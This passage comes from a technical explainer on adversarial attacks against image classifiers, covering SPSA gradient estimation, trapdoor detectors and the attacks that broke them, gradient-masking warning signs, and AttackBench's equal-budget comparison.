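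Longer probes also help against a randomised defence, where two runs on the same input give different margins. If this randomness has a standard deviation of 0.1, a probe size of 0.01 gives an error of about 7 in each slope, as large as the largest slope in the example. With a probe size of 0.2, the error is only about 0.35. However, a long probe measures the average slope between two distant points, which on a curved function may differ from the slope at the current input.

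### What does an estimate cost?

The noise in the estimate has a simple formula when the margin is linear. Let D be the number of input values and g the true gradient. The slope along v is g1v1 + g2v2 + ... + gDvD, and the estimate for input i is this sum multiplied by vi. Since vi² = 1,

estimate for input i = gi + the sum over all j ≠ i of gj · vi · vj

The term gi is the right answer, and the rest is noise from the other inputs. Each product vi · vj is +1 or -1 with equal probability, so the noise averages to zero. The products are also uncorrelated with each other, so their variances add up to ‖g‖² - gi², where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. Adding this over all D inputs gives D‖g‖² - ‖g‖², and averaging n independent directions divides the result by n:

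total variance = (D - 1)/n · ‖g‖²

In the three-input example, ‖g‖² is 21, so an estimate from one direction has a total variance of 42. We get the same value from the estimates in the table. Their squared lengths are 147, 27, 3 and 75, which average 63, and subtracting 21 leaves 42.

An attacker who uses n directions pays for 2n queries per step. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528. The next table gives the typical length of the noise as a multiple of the gradient's length, and the approximate cosine between the estimate and the true gradient:

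| Directions | Queries per step | Noise, CIFAR-10 | Cosine, CIFAR-10 | Noise, ImageNet | Cosine, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 512 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 24 | 0.04 |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | 1.2 | 0.63 | 8.6 | 0.12 |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 4.3 | 0.23 |

SPSA is therefore a poor way to get an accurate gradient. With 6,144 queries on a CIFAR-10 image, measuring each value separately would give the exact gradient of a linear function, while the noise in the SPSA estimate would be as large as the gradient. SPSA's advantage is that an attacker can use a much rougher estimate. *BOND* (2025), which concerns training networks with black-box components, describes the same trade-off, in which averaging more directions improves the estimate but uses some of the queries that SPSA saves. It also cites a theoretical result that SPSA converges more slowly than exact-gradient methods, by a factor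 of about the square root of D. That factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 390 for ImageNet.

A rough gradient estimate can be good enough because so many inputs contribute to the change in the margin. If every value of an ImageNet gradient had the same size, an estimate from 8,192 directions would have the right sign for about 59% of the values. Changing every input value according to these signs would move the margin 18% as far as a step with every sign correct. The errors are also independent from one step to the next, so over many steps they partly cancel while the correct part accumulates.

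Uesato and colleagues' results on undefended networks fit this. On CIFAR-10, SPSA lowered accuracy from 94.5% to less than 5% within 2,048 model evaluations, a third of the number needed to measure the effect of each input value once.

The full attack still takes about 1.6 million queries for one image (100 steps of 16,384 queries each), though Uesato and colleagues report that many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps. They chose these settings to find adversarial examples reliably, and suggest smaller batches when queries are limited. They also judge gradient-free attacks orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones, which rules them out for adversarial training.

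Recent work looks for better gradient estimates that need fewer queries. According to *ZO-SAM* (2026), methods that smooth the function give biased estimates, while methods based on linear interpolation are often more accurate but need many more queries per step. Another approach reuses information from earlier steps to reduce the variance of the estimates. *New Insight of Variance reduce in Zero-Order Hard-Thresholding* (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 by looking for a single perturbation of a few pixels that fools the network on ten images of the same class. In most of the tests, at least one variance-reduced method beat the plain version. The best method differed from class to class, so an attacker would not know in advance which one to use.

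### BPDA and SPSA on the same defences

Two defences allow a rough comparison of SPSA with BPDA. One is PixelDefend, by Song and others, which uses a PixelCNN, a generative network that estimates how probable an image is. Before classification, PixelDefend searches for the most probable image within a set distance of the input. Song and others argued that adversarial examples mostly lie in improbable regions, so this search should remove the perturbation.

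Their idea holds only when attackers ignore the PixelCNN. Uesato and colleagues used it as a detector, with a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images, and it caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples on CIFAR-10. They then added a penalty for improbable images to PGD's loss, and the detector caught none of the new examples.

Attacking the full defence is harder because the search for a probable image takes many steps and the gradient vanishes along the way. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA on the whole system and cut its accuracy to 10%, compared with 75% against FGSM examples made for the undefended network, both at an epsilon of 8/255. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA at about the same epsilon and cut accuracy to 9%, compared with the 46% that Song and others had claimed.

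The two attacks were tested differently, so their similar results don't show that they are equally strong. Athalye and colleagues substituted a newer generative network, PixelCNN++, and rounded its output to 256 levels. Uesato and colleagues kept the output continuous so that they could run the defence's search by gradient descent instead of pixel by pixel. Because every query runs the whole search, they had enough computation for only 100 images, and the accuracy under SPSA could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 18%. They acknowledge that an attack using more computation might find more errors. Both results show that PixelDefend adds little robustness, and Athalye and colleagues also found that it adds none to a network that is already adversarially trained.

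JPEG compression is the other defense attacked with both SPSA and BPDA. On ImageNet, with an epsilon of 2/255, Uesato and colleagues first tested the defended classifier on PGD examples made for the undefended one, which left 15% accuracy. Running SPSA on the defended classifier left 0%. This drop doesn't measure how much better SPSA is than a gradient attack on the same model, since the PGD examples were made for a different one. Athalye and colleagues also broke JPEG compression, using identity BPDA, but under an L2 limit.

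On the three-input classifier, SPSA does better than identity BPDA when the defender's layer shrinks every change to x1 by a factor of 100. Identity BPDA wastes most of the L2 limit on x1, but the same four SPSA directions as before average to the true gradient, (0.04, -2, 1), because each query passes through the real layer. BPDA is still the better choice for an attacker with a good stand-in for the layer, because it needs one backward pass per step, while SPSA needs thousands of queries.

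### SPSA as a check on PGD

When a black-box attack finds more errors than a white-box one, it is a sign of gradient masking, as with the Inception network trained on one-step examples. Athalye and colleagues saw the same sign in thermometer encoding with adversarial training. Accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack used by the defense's designers, but only 67% on adversarial examples made on a different network.

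Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to look for this sign in a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD with the method of Mądry and colleagues. At an epsilon of 8/255, the network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images, so the two attacks together would leave 46.8% accuracy. The lowest margins the two attacks reached were also similar on almost every image.

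This is good evidence that small-scale irregularities are not preventing PGD from finding the network's adversarial examples. SPSA can find errors in a model with a useless gradient, as it did with PixelDefend, but it found almost nothing new here. The result is weaker evidence that PGD is close to the best possible attack. Both attacks lower the same margin by small steps, so they may get stuck in the same places. Croce and Hein's longer PGD runs later found more errors in the network of Mądry and colleagues, so SPSA's agreement with PGD had not shown that few errors remained. Uesato and colleagues call their own evidence "far from conclusive".

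The check is even less informative when SPSA is too weak to succeed on the model. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski et al., 2019) tested three adversarially trained ImageNet networks with SPSA at an epsilon of 16/255, using batches of 4,096, 100 steps and random target classes. The networks kept 60–64% accuracy, and the attack produced the target class on about 2% of images.

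One of the three was a denoising network by Xie and others, for which the results were:

| Attack | Accuracy | Target reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.02% | |
| SPSA, 100 steps | 63.70% | 1.90% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 45.84% | 27.36% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 43.39% | 32.54% |

(The SPSA figures come from a random sample of 1,000 images, the others from the full test set.)

Zoran and colleagues count SPSA's failure as further evidence against gradient masking, but they also note that the attack's weakness makes the accuracies less informative. That weakness also undermines the evidence against masking. Assuming 4,096 directions and pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, the variance formula gives noise about six times as long as the gradient in their estimates, so the attack might have failed whether or not the gradient was masked. A better test would run SPSA with the same settings on a similar network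 known to mask its gradient, to see whether it can detect the masking there.

### Does SPSA reach the global optimum?

Maryak and Chin proved in 2001 that SPSA can converge to a function's global minimum under certain conditions, because its random directions add noise that can carry the search out of a local minimum. Under those conditions, the attack would find the strongest perturbation within epsilon, but Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions do not hold exactly. They cite the theorem to show that probing at a finite distance is fundamentally different from using an exact gradient, which describes the function only in an infinitely small region.

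The paper's results show that SPSA does not always find the global minimum of the margin. PGD fooled the adversarially trained network on about 4.2% of images where SPSA did not, which would be impossible if SPSA had reached the global minimum on those images.

We should expect this because the theorem describes what happens as the number of steps grows without limit, while the attack takes at most 100. Averaging 8,192 directions also removes much of the noise that is supposed to help the search escape local optima.

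The length of the probes can help, but only if it suits the function. Suppose that an attacker can change a single input by d, up to 0.1 either way, and that straight lines connect these values of the margin:

| d | -0.1 | -0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | -0.1 |

The only adversarial examples lie near d = 0.1. Starting from d = 0, probes of 0.01 give an estimated slope of 5, so the search moves left and settles at -0.04, where the margin is 0.1. Probes of 0.1 give an estimated slope of -2.5, so the search moves right, towards the adversarial examples. The random choice of direction doesn't affect either search, because +1 and -1 give the same estimate.

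At some inputs, SPSA estimates a slope of zero at every probe length r. In the curved example used for PGD, the margin was 0.5 - 100 · d1 · d2, and its gradient was zero at the original input. Moving from that input by r·v or by -r·v gives the same product d1 · d2, so the two margins are equal and every estimated slope is zero. SPSA therefore needs a random start here, as PGD does.

### Other attacks without backpropagation

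Natural evolution strategies (NES) are nearly the same method as SPSA. The attacker draws the entries of each direction from a normal distribution instead of choosing +1 or -1, and multiplies the slope by the direction, since dividing would not work when some entries are close to zero. For a linear function with the same two-sided probes, the total variance of the gradient estimate is (D + 1)/n · ‖g‖² instead of (D - 1)/n · ‖g‖², a negligible difference for an image.

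Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) instead measures and changes a limited number of individual input values at each step. Uesato and colleagues compared all three on an undefended ImageNet network, using 100 images, an epsilon of 2/255 and up to 300 steps. The network had 75% accuracy before the attacks, and these accuracies after them:

| Batch size | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
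| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES never differed by more than one image, as one would expect from the variance formulas. ZOO did far worse, probably because it changes only a few values at a time and so leaves most of an L-infinity limit unused. With a batch size of 256, 300 steps can reach at most 76,800 values, about half of those in a 224 × 224 picture. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to ZOO, since Uesato and colleagues left out two techniques its designers had used to make it practical on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, all three attacks brought accuracy to zero within 32,768 evaluations.

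Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and others (2020), does not estimate a gradient. As *DeepProv* (2025) describes it, the attack first adds vertical stripes to the image, then tries random square changes and keeps a change only if the model's loss improves. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) says the attack needs only the output probabilities and continues until the model makes an error.

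On the three-input classifier, a similar search can change each value by +0.11 or -0.11. Suppose it starts at (0.39, 0.39, 0.61), where the margin is 0.59. Switching x2 to 0.61 lowers the margin to 0.15, so the attacker keeps the change. Switching x1 to 0.61 would raise the margin to 1.03, so the attacker rejects it. Switching x3 to 0.39 lowers the margin to -0.07, so the classifier is wrong after four queries.

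Each trial moves values to the edge of their range, so flat spots around the original input do not stop the search. In the curved example that defeats SPSA without a random start, setting d1 to 0.1 and d2 to -0.1 gives a margin of 1.5, and switching d2 to 0.1 lowers the margin to -0.5. On the rounded classifier with an epsilon of 0.15, every trial crosses a rounding threshold, so the attacker always sees its effect.

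Square Attack has taken over much of SPSA's role as a check for gradient masking. Croce and Hein included it in AutoAttack, and *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses it alongside PGD for the same purpose. In a benchmark from *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), Square Attack succeeded on all 100 selected images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The paper's own method, which searches a smoothed version of the objective, found much smaller perturbations but succeeded less often on ImageNet. Square Attack's larger perturbations are not much of a weakness, because it works within a fixed budget rather than minimizing perturbation size.

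Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, compared the directions that PGD, SPSA and Square Attack find. They built small networks with fewer internal dimensions than classes, so that the classes' directions overlap. These networks are linear, so the best L2 perturbation for moving from one class to another can be calculated from the weights. An attack that finds the ideal direction has a cosine of 1 with this perturbation, while random directions average zero.

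With 30 classes in 10 dimensions, the average cosine was 0.95 for PGD and 0.86 for SPSA. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, it was 0.97 for PGD, 0.79 for SPSA and 0.55 for Square Attack. Stevinson and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that all three attacks exploit the same overlap between classes.

The figures are not a ranking of the attacks by strength. A linear network is ideal for PGD because the network's gradient is the same everywhere. The L2 optimum is the wrong standard for an attack with an L-infinity limit. On the three-input classifier, FGSM finds the best possible L-infinity perturbation, but that perturbation's cosine with the L2 optimum is only 0.88. The cosine also does not measure how often the attack changed the predicted class.

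An attacker who knows the weights can also combine a gradient with Square Attack's rule for accepting changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) does this for attacks that may alter only a few pixels. Such attacks change each chosen pixel by a large amount, and the paper proves that the gradient's prediction for such a large change can be wrong by an amount that depends on the local curvature. The gradient's sign is more reliable than its size. The attack therefore uses the gradient to propose pixels and its sign to set their new values, then runs the model and keeps each change only if it helps.

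## Can a model withstand all six attacks and still be weak?

A model can withstand all six attacks and still be weak. Shan and colleagues tested a defence against these six attacks, and its detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial examples from each. But an attack designed to beat that defence evaded the detector nearly 90% of the time.

### A planted weakness

Shan and colleagues don't try to stop attackers from finding adversarial examples. They train a weakness of their own choosing into the network, which they call a trapdoor, and watch for inputs that use it. To protect every class, the owner of the network does the following for each one:

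1. Choose a faint pattern of five small squares, filled with random values and placed at random positions.
2. Blend the pattern into some training images and label them with the protected class. The pattern has a weight of 0.1, so a pixel of 0.5 under a pattern value of 1 becomes 0.55.
3. Train the network on ordinary and patterned images together, so that it classifies normally but returns the protected class when the pattern is present.
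4. Run many patterned images through the finished network and average the activations just before the softmax. This average is the trapdoor's signature.
5. Compare the activations of each new input with the signature of the class it receives, and raise an alarm if the cosine between them is too high.

Attackers plant backdoors in much the same way, but here the owner does it.

The three-input classifier shows why attacks fall for this. Add a fourth input, x4, which is 0.5 in every clean input, and give it a large weight:

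m(x) = 4x1 - 2x2 + x3 - 0.8 - 20(x4 - 0.5)

Clean inputs get the same margins as before, so the starting point still has a margin of 0.7. But raising x4 alone by just over 0.035 now causes an error. Suppose that a detector flags any input with x4 above 0.51. These perturbations bring the margin to zero:

| Attack | Perturbation | Share of the drop in margin due to x4 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | (-0.026, 0.026, -0.026, 0.026) | 74% |
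| Carlini-Wagner | (-0.007, 0.003, -0.002, 0.033) | 95% |
| Elastic Net, large β | (0, 0, 0, 0.035) | 100% |

The detector catches all of them, as well as BPDA's perturbation, which is the same as PGD's. SPSA finds the trapdoor especially easily because its estimate of the margin's slope for x4 from a single random direction always lies between -27 and -13, so it always has the right sign.

An attacker who leaves x4 at 0.5 is attacking the original classifier. The input (0.39, 0.61, 0.39, 0.5) has a margin of -0.07 and does not trigger the detector. The old weakness is still there, but the six attacks miss it because they follow a shorter route through x4.

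Shan and colleagues prove that a model will very probably classify an adversarial example as the protected class if the example's activations resemble those of a patterned image. They acknowledge that they don't prove every successful adversarial example has such activations.

### Six attacks, six high scores

The attacker in these tests knows the network's architecture and weights but doesn't have the training data or the detector. In the main tests, the attacker also doesn't know that the defence exists. Shan and colleagues assume that the owner can keep the detector secret, and can replace it and the trapdoors if it leaks. Replacing the trapdoors means retraining the network.

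All the attacks were targeted, and nearly all reached their target more than 90% of the time when no detector was in place. With a trapdoor for every class and a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, the detector caught these shares of the adversarial examples:

| Data | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Elastic Net | BPDA | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.1% | 100% | 96.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
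| Traffic signs | 98.3% | 98.1% | 95.6% | 96.5% | 97.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Faces | 94.8% | 100% | 98.7% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.3% |

The trapdoors lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 1.04 points, even in the face network, which has 1,283 classes. False alarms are a bigger problem. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms for every attack.

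The six attacks are too similar for their results in the table to count as six separate confirmations. The networks consist of ordinary layers, so BPDA should be equivalent to PGD, and its results are within 2.5 points of PGD's on every dataset. The other attacks measure distance or obtain their gradient differently, but all of them make local changes that favour the target class. If six independent attacks each had a 50% chance of finding a weakness, all six would miss it only 1.6% of the time. If the attacks always succeeded or failed together, that figure would be 50%.

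A detector can score well against all six attacks and still be weak, as Shan and colleagues' comparison with older detectors shows. MagNet caught 93–95% of the adversarial examples on average, depending on the dataset, and the nearest-neighbour detector of Ma and others caught 85–92%, but other researchers had already broken both. When Shan and colleagues raised the Carlini-Wagner confidence parameter from 0 to 50, the detector of Ma and others caught less than 2% of the examples. The trapdoor detector still caught at least 97%, because a higher-confidence attack follows the planted shortcut even further.

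### How the trapdoor defence fell

Shan and colleagues also tried attacks that took the defence into account. Several aimed to get rid of the trapdoors:

- Pruning the network's redundant units cost more than 32 points of clean accuracy, and fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples made on the pruned network fooled the defended one.
- Training the network to forget its trapdoors produced examples that the detector mostly missed, but at most 6.7% of them reached their target on the defended network.
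- Examples made on the original network, from before the trapdoors, succeeded at most 3% of the time.
- A copy of the network, trained on its answers to queries, inherited the trapdoors, and the detector caught over 95% of the examples made on the copy.

After a conference accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini offered to test the defence. His attacks leave the trapdoors in place and avoid them. The first assumes the attacker knows the trapdoors and can therefore compute their signatures. It searches for an input that the network assigns to the target class but whose activations are as far as possible from the signature. On MNIST, nearly 90% of these attacks fooled the network and escaped detection.

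The second attack doesn't require knowledge of the trapdoors. It first computes ordinary adversarial examples for several images. Nearly all of them use the trapdoor, so their activations reveal its approximate signature, and they reveal more when the trapdoor is better at attracting attacks. The attack then avoids this signature.

Shan and colleagues concede that both attacks "effectively break" the basic defence. Carlini, also writing in 2020, reports that its detection rate fell to 0% with no increase in the permitted distortion.

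Checking a random 5% of the network's units, and changing the selection often, reduced the first attack's success rate to about 40%. Adding several trapdoors per class reduced the second attack's success rate to less than 40%. Each figure comes from only 50 attacks, so if the measured rate is 40%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. An attacker who can try several images would still succeed quickly.

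The first round of adaptive attacks failed because it concentrated on removing the trapdoor, which the attacker doesn't need to do. The attacker needs an input that the network misclassifies and the detector accepts. An attack that tests only for misclassification will stop and report success once the network misclassifies the input, even if the detector catches it. Evaluators therefore have to work out what would defeat the whole system, then check that the attack's objective measures it.

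An evaluator who knows how a defence works can still miss its weaknesses by choosing a poor attack. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and others broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks.

### Five warning signs of gradient masking

A test for gradient masking would probably not have exposed the trapdoor defence, because the network's gradient leads straight to adversarial examples, only to ones that the detector recognises. Such tests are meant for defences where the search itself fails. Athalye and colleagues described five behaviours that often accompany obfuscated gradients, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examine their use as a checklist. There is a simple reason to be suspicious of each:

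| Warning sign | Why it should not happen |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks do better than iterative ones | An iterative attack computes a new gradient at every step. If it does worse, the later gradients are probably leading it astray. |
| Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones | A white-box attacker can run every black-box attack too. If following the model's own gradient gives worse results, the gradient is a poor guide. |
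| Attacks without a distortion limit do not always succeed | Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with one from another class. |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses | Within a small region, a search with a useful gradient should beat guessing. |
| A larger epsilon does not raise the success rate | The larger region contains every perturbation from the smaller one and many more. |

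The classifier that rounds its inputs to the nearest multiple of 0.25 shows the last three signs. FGSM leaves the starting point unchanged at any epsilon, even though an attacker with no limit on the perturbation could set x1 to zero, which gives a margin of -1.3. With an epsilon of 0.15, 50 random guesses would almost certainly include an adversarial example.

A badly configured attack can produce the same warning signs on a model whose gradient is good. For example, raising epsilon barely helps PGD if its steps are too small and too few to reach the new limit. An evaluator who sees a warning sign should check the attack's settings before attributing it to the model.

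### A defence that passes all five checks

Popovic and colleagues object to using the list as proof that a defence does not mask its gradient. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case, but several later papers treated a clean result as sufficient.

The counterexample is parametric noise injection (PNI), by Rakin and others, which adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs. Training adjusts the strength of the noise and includes adversarial examples. PNI's designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

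Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with and without PNI on 100 ImageNet classes. They then ran ten-step PGD with five restarts, first following one noisy gradient per step and then using EOT with 25 gradients per step. These are the results for the plain network and two versions of PNI at an epsilon of 4/255:

| Network | Clean images | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
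| Without noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | |
| Noise in the weights, one strength per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Noise in the weights, one strength per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise appears to add about ten points of robustness. With averaged gradients, both noisy networks do worse than the plain one. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 noisy networks in total, including six vision transformers, and found the same reversal in every one.

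The size of the loss is less certain. Averaging is pointless on a network without noise, but it made the attack on the noisy networks take 25 times as much computation. If the plain network had faced a longer PGD run that used the same amount of computation, its accuracy might also have fallen somewhat. The noise would then look less harmful, but the apparent ten-point gain would not return.

The checklist probably misses PNI because the noise only weakens the gradient. A noisy gradient still points partly in the right direction, so more steps and a larger epsilon still help. In the first noisy network, one-step FGSM reduced accuracy to 71.24% and ten-step PGD reduced it to 60.60%, and PGD should be the stronger attack when a model's gradients are reliable. But a single FGSM step with averaged gradients reduced accuracy to 60.64%, so averaging helped the attack about as much as nine extra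 steps.

Popovic and colleagues relied on the designers' report for the five checks and did not repeat all of them on their own networks. They recommend adding EOT to the test but do not claim it would catch every remaining case.

### When SPSA finds what PGD misses

SPSA and PGD normally agree on an ordinary adversarially trained network. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports a clear exception. It studies methods that concentrate adversarial training on images close to the decision boundary. GAIRAT gives more weight to training images that PGD can break in a few steps, and MMA tries to increase each image's distance from the boundary. The paper's own method, SOVR, switches to a different loss for images with small margins.

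On CIFAR-10, with an epsilon of 8/255, ResNet-18 networks kept these accuracies:

| Training | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 52.5% | 50.0% | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| GAIRAT | 62.0% | 40.0% | 47.4% | 37.7% |
| MMA | 51.6% | 51.0% | 56.3% | 37.2% |
| SOVR | 50.9% | 51.5% | 57.7% | 49.4% |

Against ordinary adversarial training, SPSA is weaker than PGD, as expected with only 256 random samples per step. Against GAIRAT, the same SPSA attack lowers accuracy 14.6 points further than PGD does, which is the second warning sign. Under PGD on cross-entropy, GAIRAT looks like the best of the seven methods compared and SOVR the worst, but under AutoAttack, SOVR comes first and GAIRAT second to last.

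PGD on the margin follows the network's gradient and finds even more errors than SPSA, so the gradient of the margin is still useful. The problem therefore seems to be the cross-entropy loss rather than the obfuscated gradients that Kanai and colleagues infer from the SPSA result. SPSA as Uesato and colleagues designed it lowers the margin, and it may succeed here more for that reason than because it avoids backpropagation.

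Kanai and colleagues also point out that GAIRAT's cross-entropy gradients are unusually small. That alone cannot explain the failure, because PGD under an L-infinity limit uses only the signs. A better explanation may follow from the formula for the gradient:

gradient of the cross-entropy = the sum over all wrong classes k of p(k) × (gradient of k's logit - gradient of the true class's logit)

where p(k) is the probability of class k. The attack therefore pushes towards every wrong class at once, in proportion to their probabilities. GAIRAT produces small differences between logits: on perturbed training images, its average margin was 0.26, against 3.66 for ordinary adversarial training. Suppose that the strongest of nine wrong classes has a logit of 1.0 and the others have 0.8. The strongest then gets only 13% of the total weight, although it is the easiest to reach. Multiplying all the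 logits by 10 raises its share to 48%, and multiplying by 100 raises it to nearly 100%.

Kanai and colleagues multiplied GAIRAT's logits during the attack, and its accuracy tended to fall as the factor grew. Croce and Hein had to do the reverse with the network of Atzmon and others, dividing its logits because they were so large.

SPSA can also miss a problem, as it does with MMA. It is weaker than PGD on this network, so comparing the two attacks gives no sign of a problem, but AutoAttack lowers accuracy 14 points further than either version of PGD.

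### Does reinforcement learning stop gradient attacks?

A recent claim shows why the choice of attack still matters. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, from June 2026, describes a way to train image classifiers by trial and error. For each image, the network either draws a label from its predicted probabilities or, half of the time, picks one completely at random. It receives a reward if the label is right. On CIFAR-10, this training raised a six-layer network's accuracy under PGD from 5.0% to 55.8% and lowered its accuracy on clean images by about two points.

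The study also attacked the networks in other ways, including the gradient-free Square Attack and PGD examples made on a different network. It repeated the tests on networks that combine each kind of training with adversarial training:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning | Ordinary, adversarial | Reinforcement, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
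| PGD examples from the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |
| PGD examples from the ordinary adversarial network | 7.2% | 7.9% | 5.7% | 22.6% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 15.4% | 16.7% | 24.9% | 36.3% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |

Reinforcement learning alone gives little protection except against PGD that uses the network's own gradient. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network cut the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 8.3%, so a black-box attack works far better than a white-box one. According to the study, the adversarial examples still exist, and the training mainly makes them harder to find.

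The PGD test looks unreliable. Its L2 limit was 7.0, 14 times the customary 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Rony and colleagues fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an average change of about 0.15. An attack allowed more than 40 times that distance should not leave an undefended network with 5% accuracy, let alone a defended one with 56%.

The gradient measurements suggest a reason. During PGD, the cosine between successive gradients was about 0.8 for the ordinary network and about -0.2 for the one trained by reinforcement learning. A negative value means successive steps partly undo each other, as in the PGD cycle on the curved margin. Shorter steps might solve this. Auto-PGD, which shortens its steps when progress stalls, finds nearly as many errors in the reinforcement-learning network as in the ordinary one.

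The combination with adversarial training is more promising. It beats ordinary adversarial training in every row of the table, by almost 13 points under Square Attack, so some of its robustness may be real. But it shows the same warning sign: examples borrowed from another network leave it with 22.6% accuracy, while attacks using its own gradient leave it with 48.6%. The comparison may also favour it because reinforcement learning ran for 2,000 epochs and ordinary training for 100, so the combined network probably saw many more adversarial examples.

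AutoAttack, which the study calls adaptive, adapts only its step size and was not designed for this defence. The transfer test is closer to an adaptive attack, because the study describes borrowing examples from an ordinary network as the natural choice for an attacker who knows that direct gradient attacks fail. A stronger test of the combined network would start from those borrowed examples and improve them with short steps on the margin. The study leaves attacks designed for reinforcement learning to future work, and these could change the result considerably, as exact gradients did for DiffPure.

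## Which attack finds the most at equal cost?

Carlini-Wagner fooled a CIFAR-10 network on every image, and 20-step PGD left the network of Mądry and colleagues with 45.8% accuracy. These results don't show which attack is stronger, because the test conditions differed. Carlini-Wagner attacked an undefended network with no limit on the perturbation, while PGD attacked a network trained to resist PGD and could change no value by more than 8/255.

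Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, give three reasons why published results can rarely be compared. Researchers choose different models and measures of success, developers of public libraries rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, and some attacks get far more computation than others.

Two attacks can even change places on the same network. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, ran PGD for 500 steps, and did the same with a Carlini-Wagner attack that they had restricted to a fixed epsilon. These are some of their success rates on CIFAR-10 networks of one design (ResNet-34):

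| Network's training | Limit | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | L-infinity, 8/255 | 48.47% | 53.70% |
| MART | L2, 1.0 | 60.42% | 48.60% |
| Ordinary PGD training | L-infinity, 4/255 | 31.53% | 32.59% |
| Ordinary PGD training | L-infinity, 12/255 | 78.79% | 77.33% |

MART is a form of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently. Carlini-Wagner leads by five points under L-infinity but trails by twelve under L2. In the last two rows, a larger epsilon alone reverses the order. The attacker's goal also matters because all the EAD tests were targeted and most PGD tests are not.

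### What does each attack cost?

The usual unit of cost is one forward or backward pass through the model. For one image, the six attacks need roughly this many:

| Attack | Passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 |
| PGD | 2 × steps × restarts | 4,000 for 100 steps and 20 restarts |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2 × steps × values of c | 18,000 for 1,000 steps and 9 values, as in the EAD paper |
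| EAD | At least 2 × steps × values of c | 18,000 or more with the same settings |
| BPDA | Those of the attack it serves, often with extra steps | 4,000 for 100 steps of PGD with 20 random draws per step |
| SPSA | 2 × directions × steps, all forward | About 1.6 million for 8,192 directions and 100 steps |

EAD may need a third pass per step, because it computes its gradient slightly beyond the current point and must check the current point separately. That would bring its total to 27,000 passes. With BPDA, each forward pass also includes the defence, which may take far longer to run than the classifier.

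An attack that makes more passes can still take less time. In one L1 test on CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues measured 892 seconds for the original version of Auto-PGD and about 280 seconds for another attack that made more passes.

### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues built *AttackBench* to compare attacks given the same amount of computation. They tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the attack designers' own code. The attacks included FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and EAD, but not BPDA or SPSA. They ran every attack untargeted, with its default settings where possible.

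The benchmark uses nine networks, five that classify CIFAR-10 images and four that classify ImageNet images. The CIFAR-10 group has one undefended network, one trained so that its robustness can be proved, two adversarially trained networks, and the network by Xiao and others, whose output jumps as the input changes. The ImageNet group has one undefended network and three adversarially trained ones.

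Each attack may make 2,000 passes per image, which allows 1,000 steps of PGD. A wrapper around the model counts the passes and saves the smallest successful perturbation, even if the attack returns a larger one it found later. After 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack can keep running but makes no progress.

Fixed-budget attacks need an extra search for the smallest epsilon that works. Under L-infinity, the search starts at an epsilon of 1/255 and doubles it until the attack succeeds. It then bisects the remaining interval, so if PGD fails at 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255, the next attempt uses 6/255. Ten attempts share the 2,000 passes, which leaves PGD about 100 steps for each.

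### How the optimality score works

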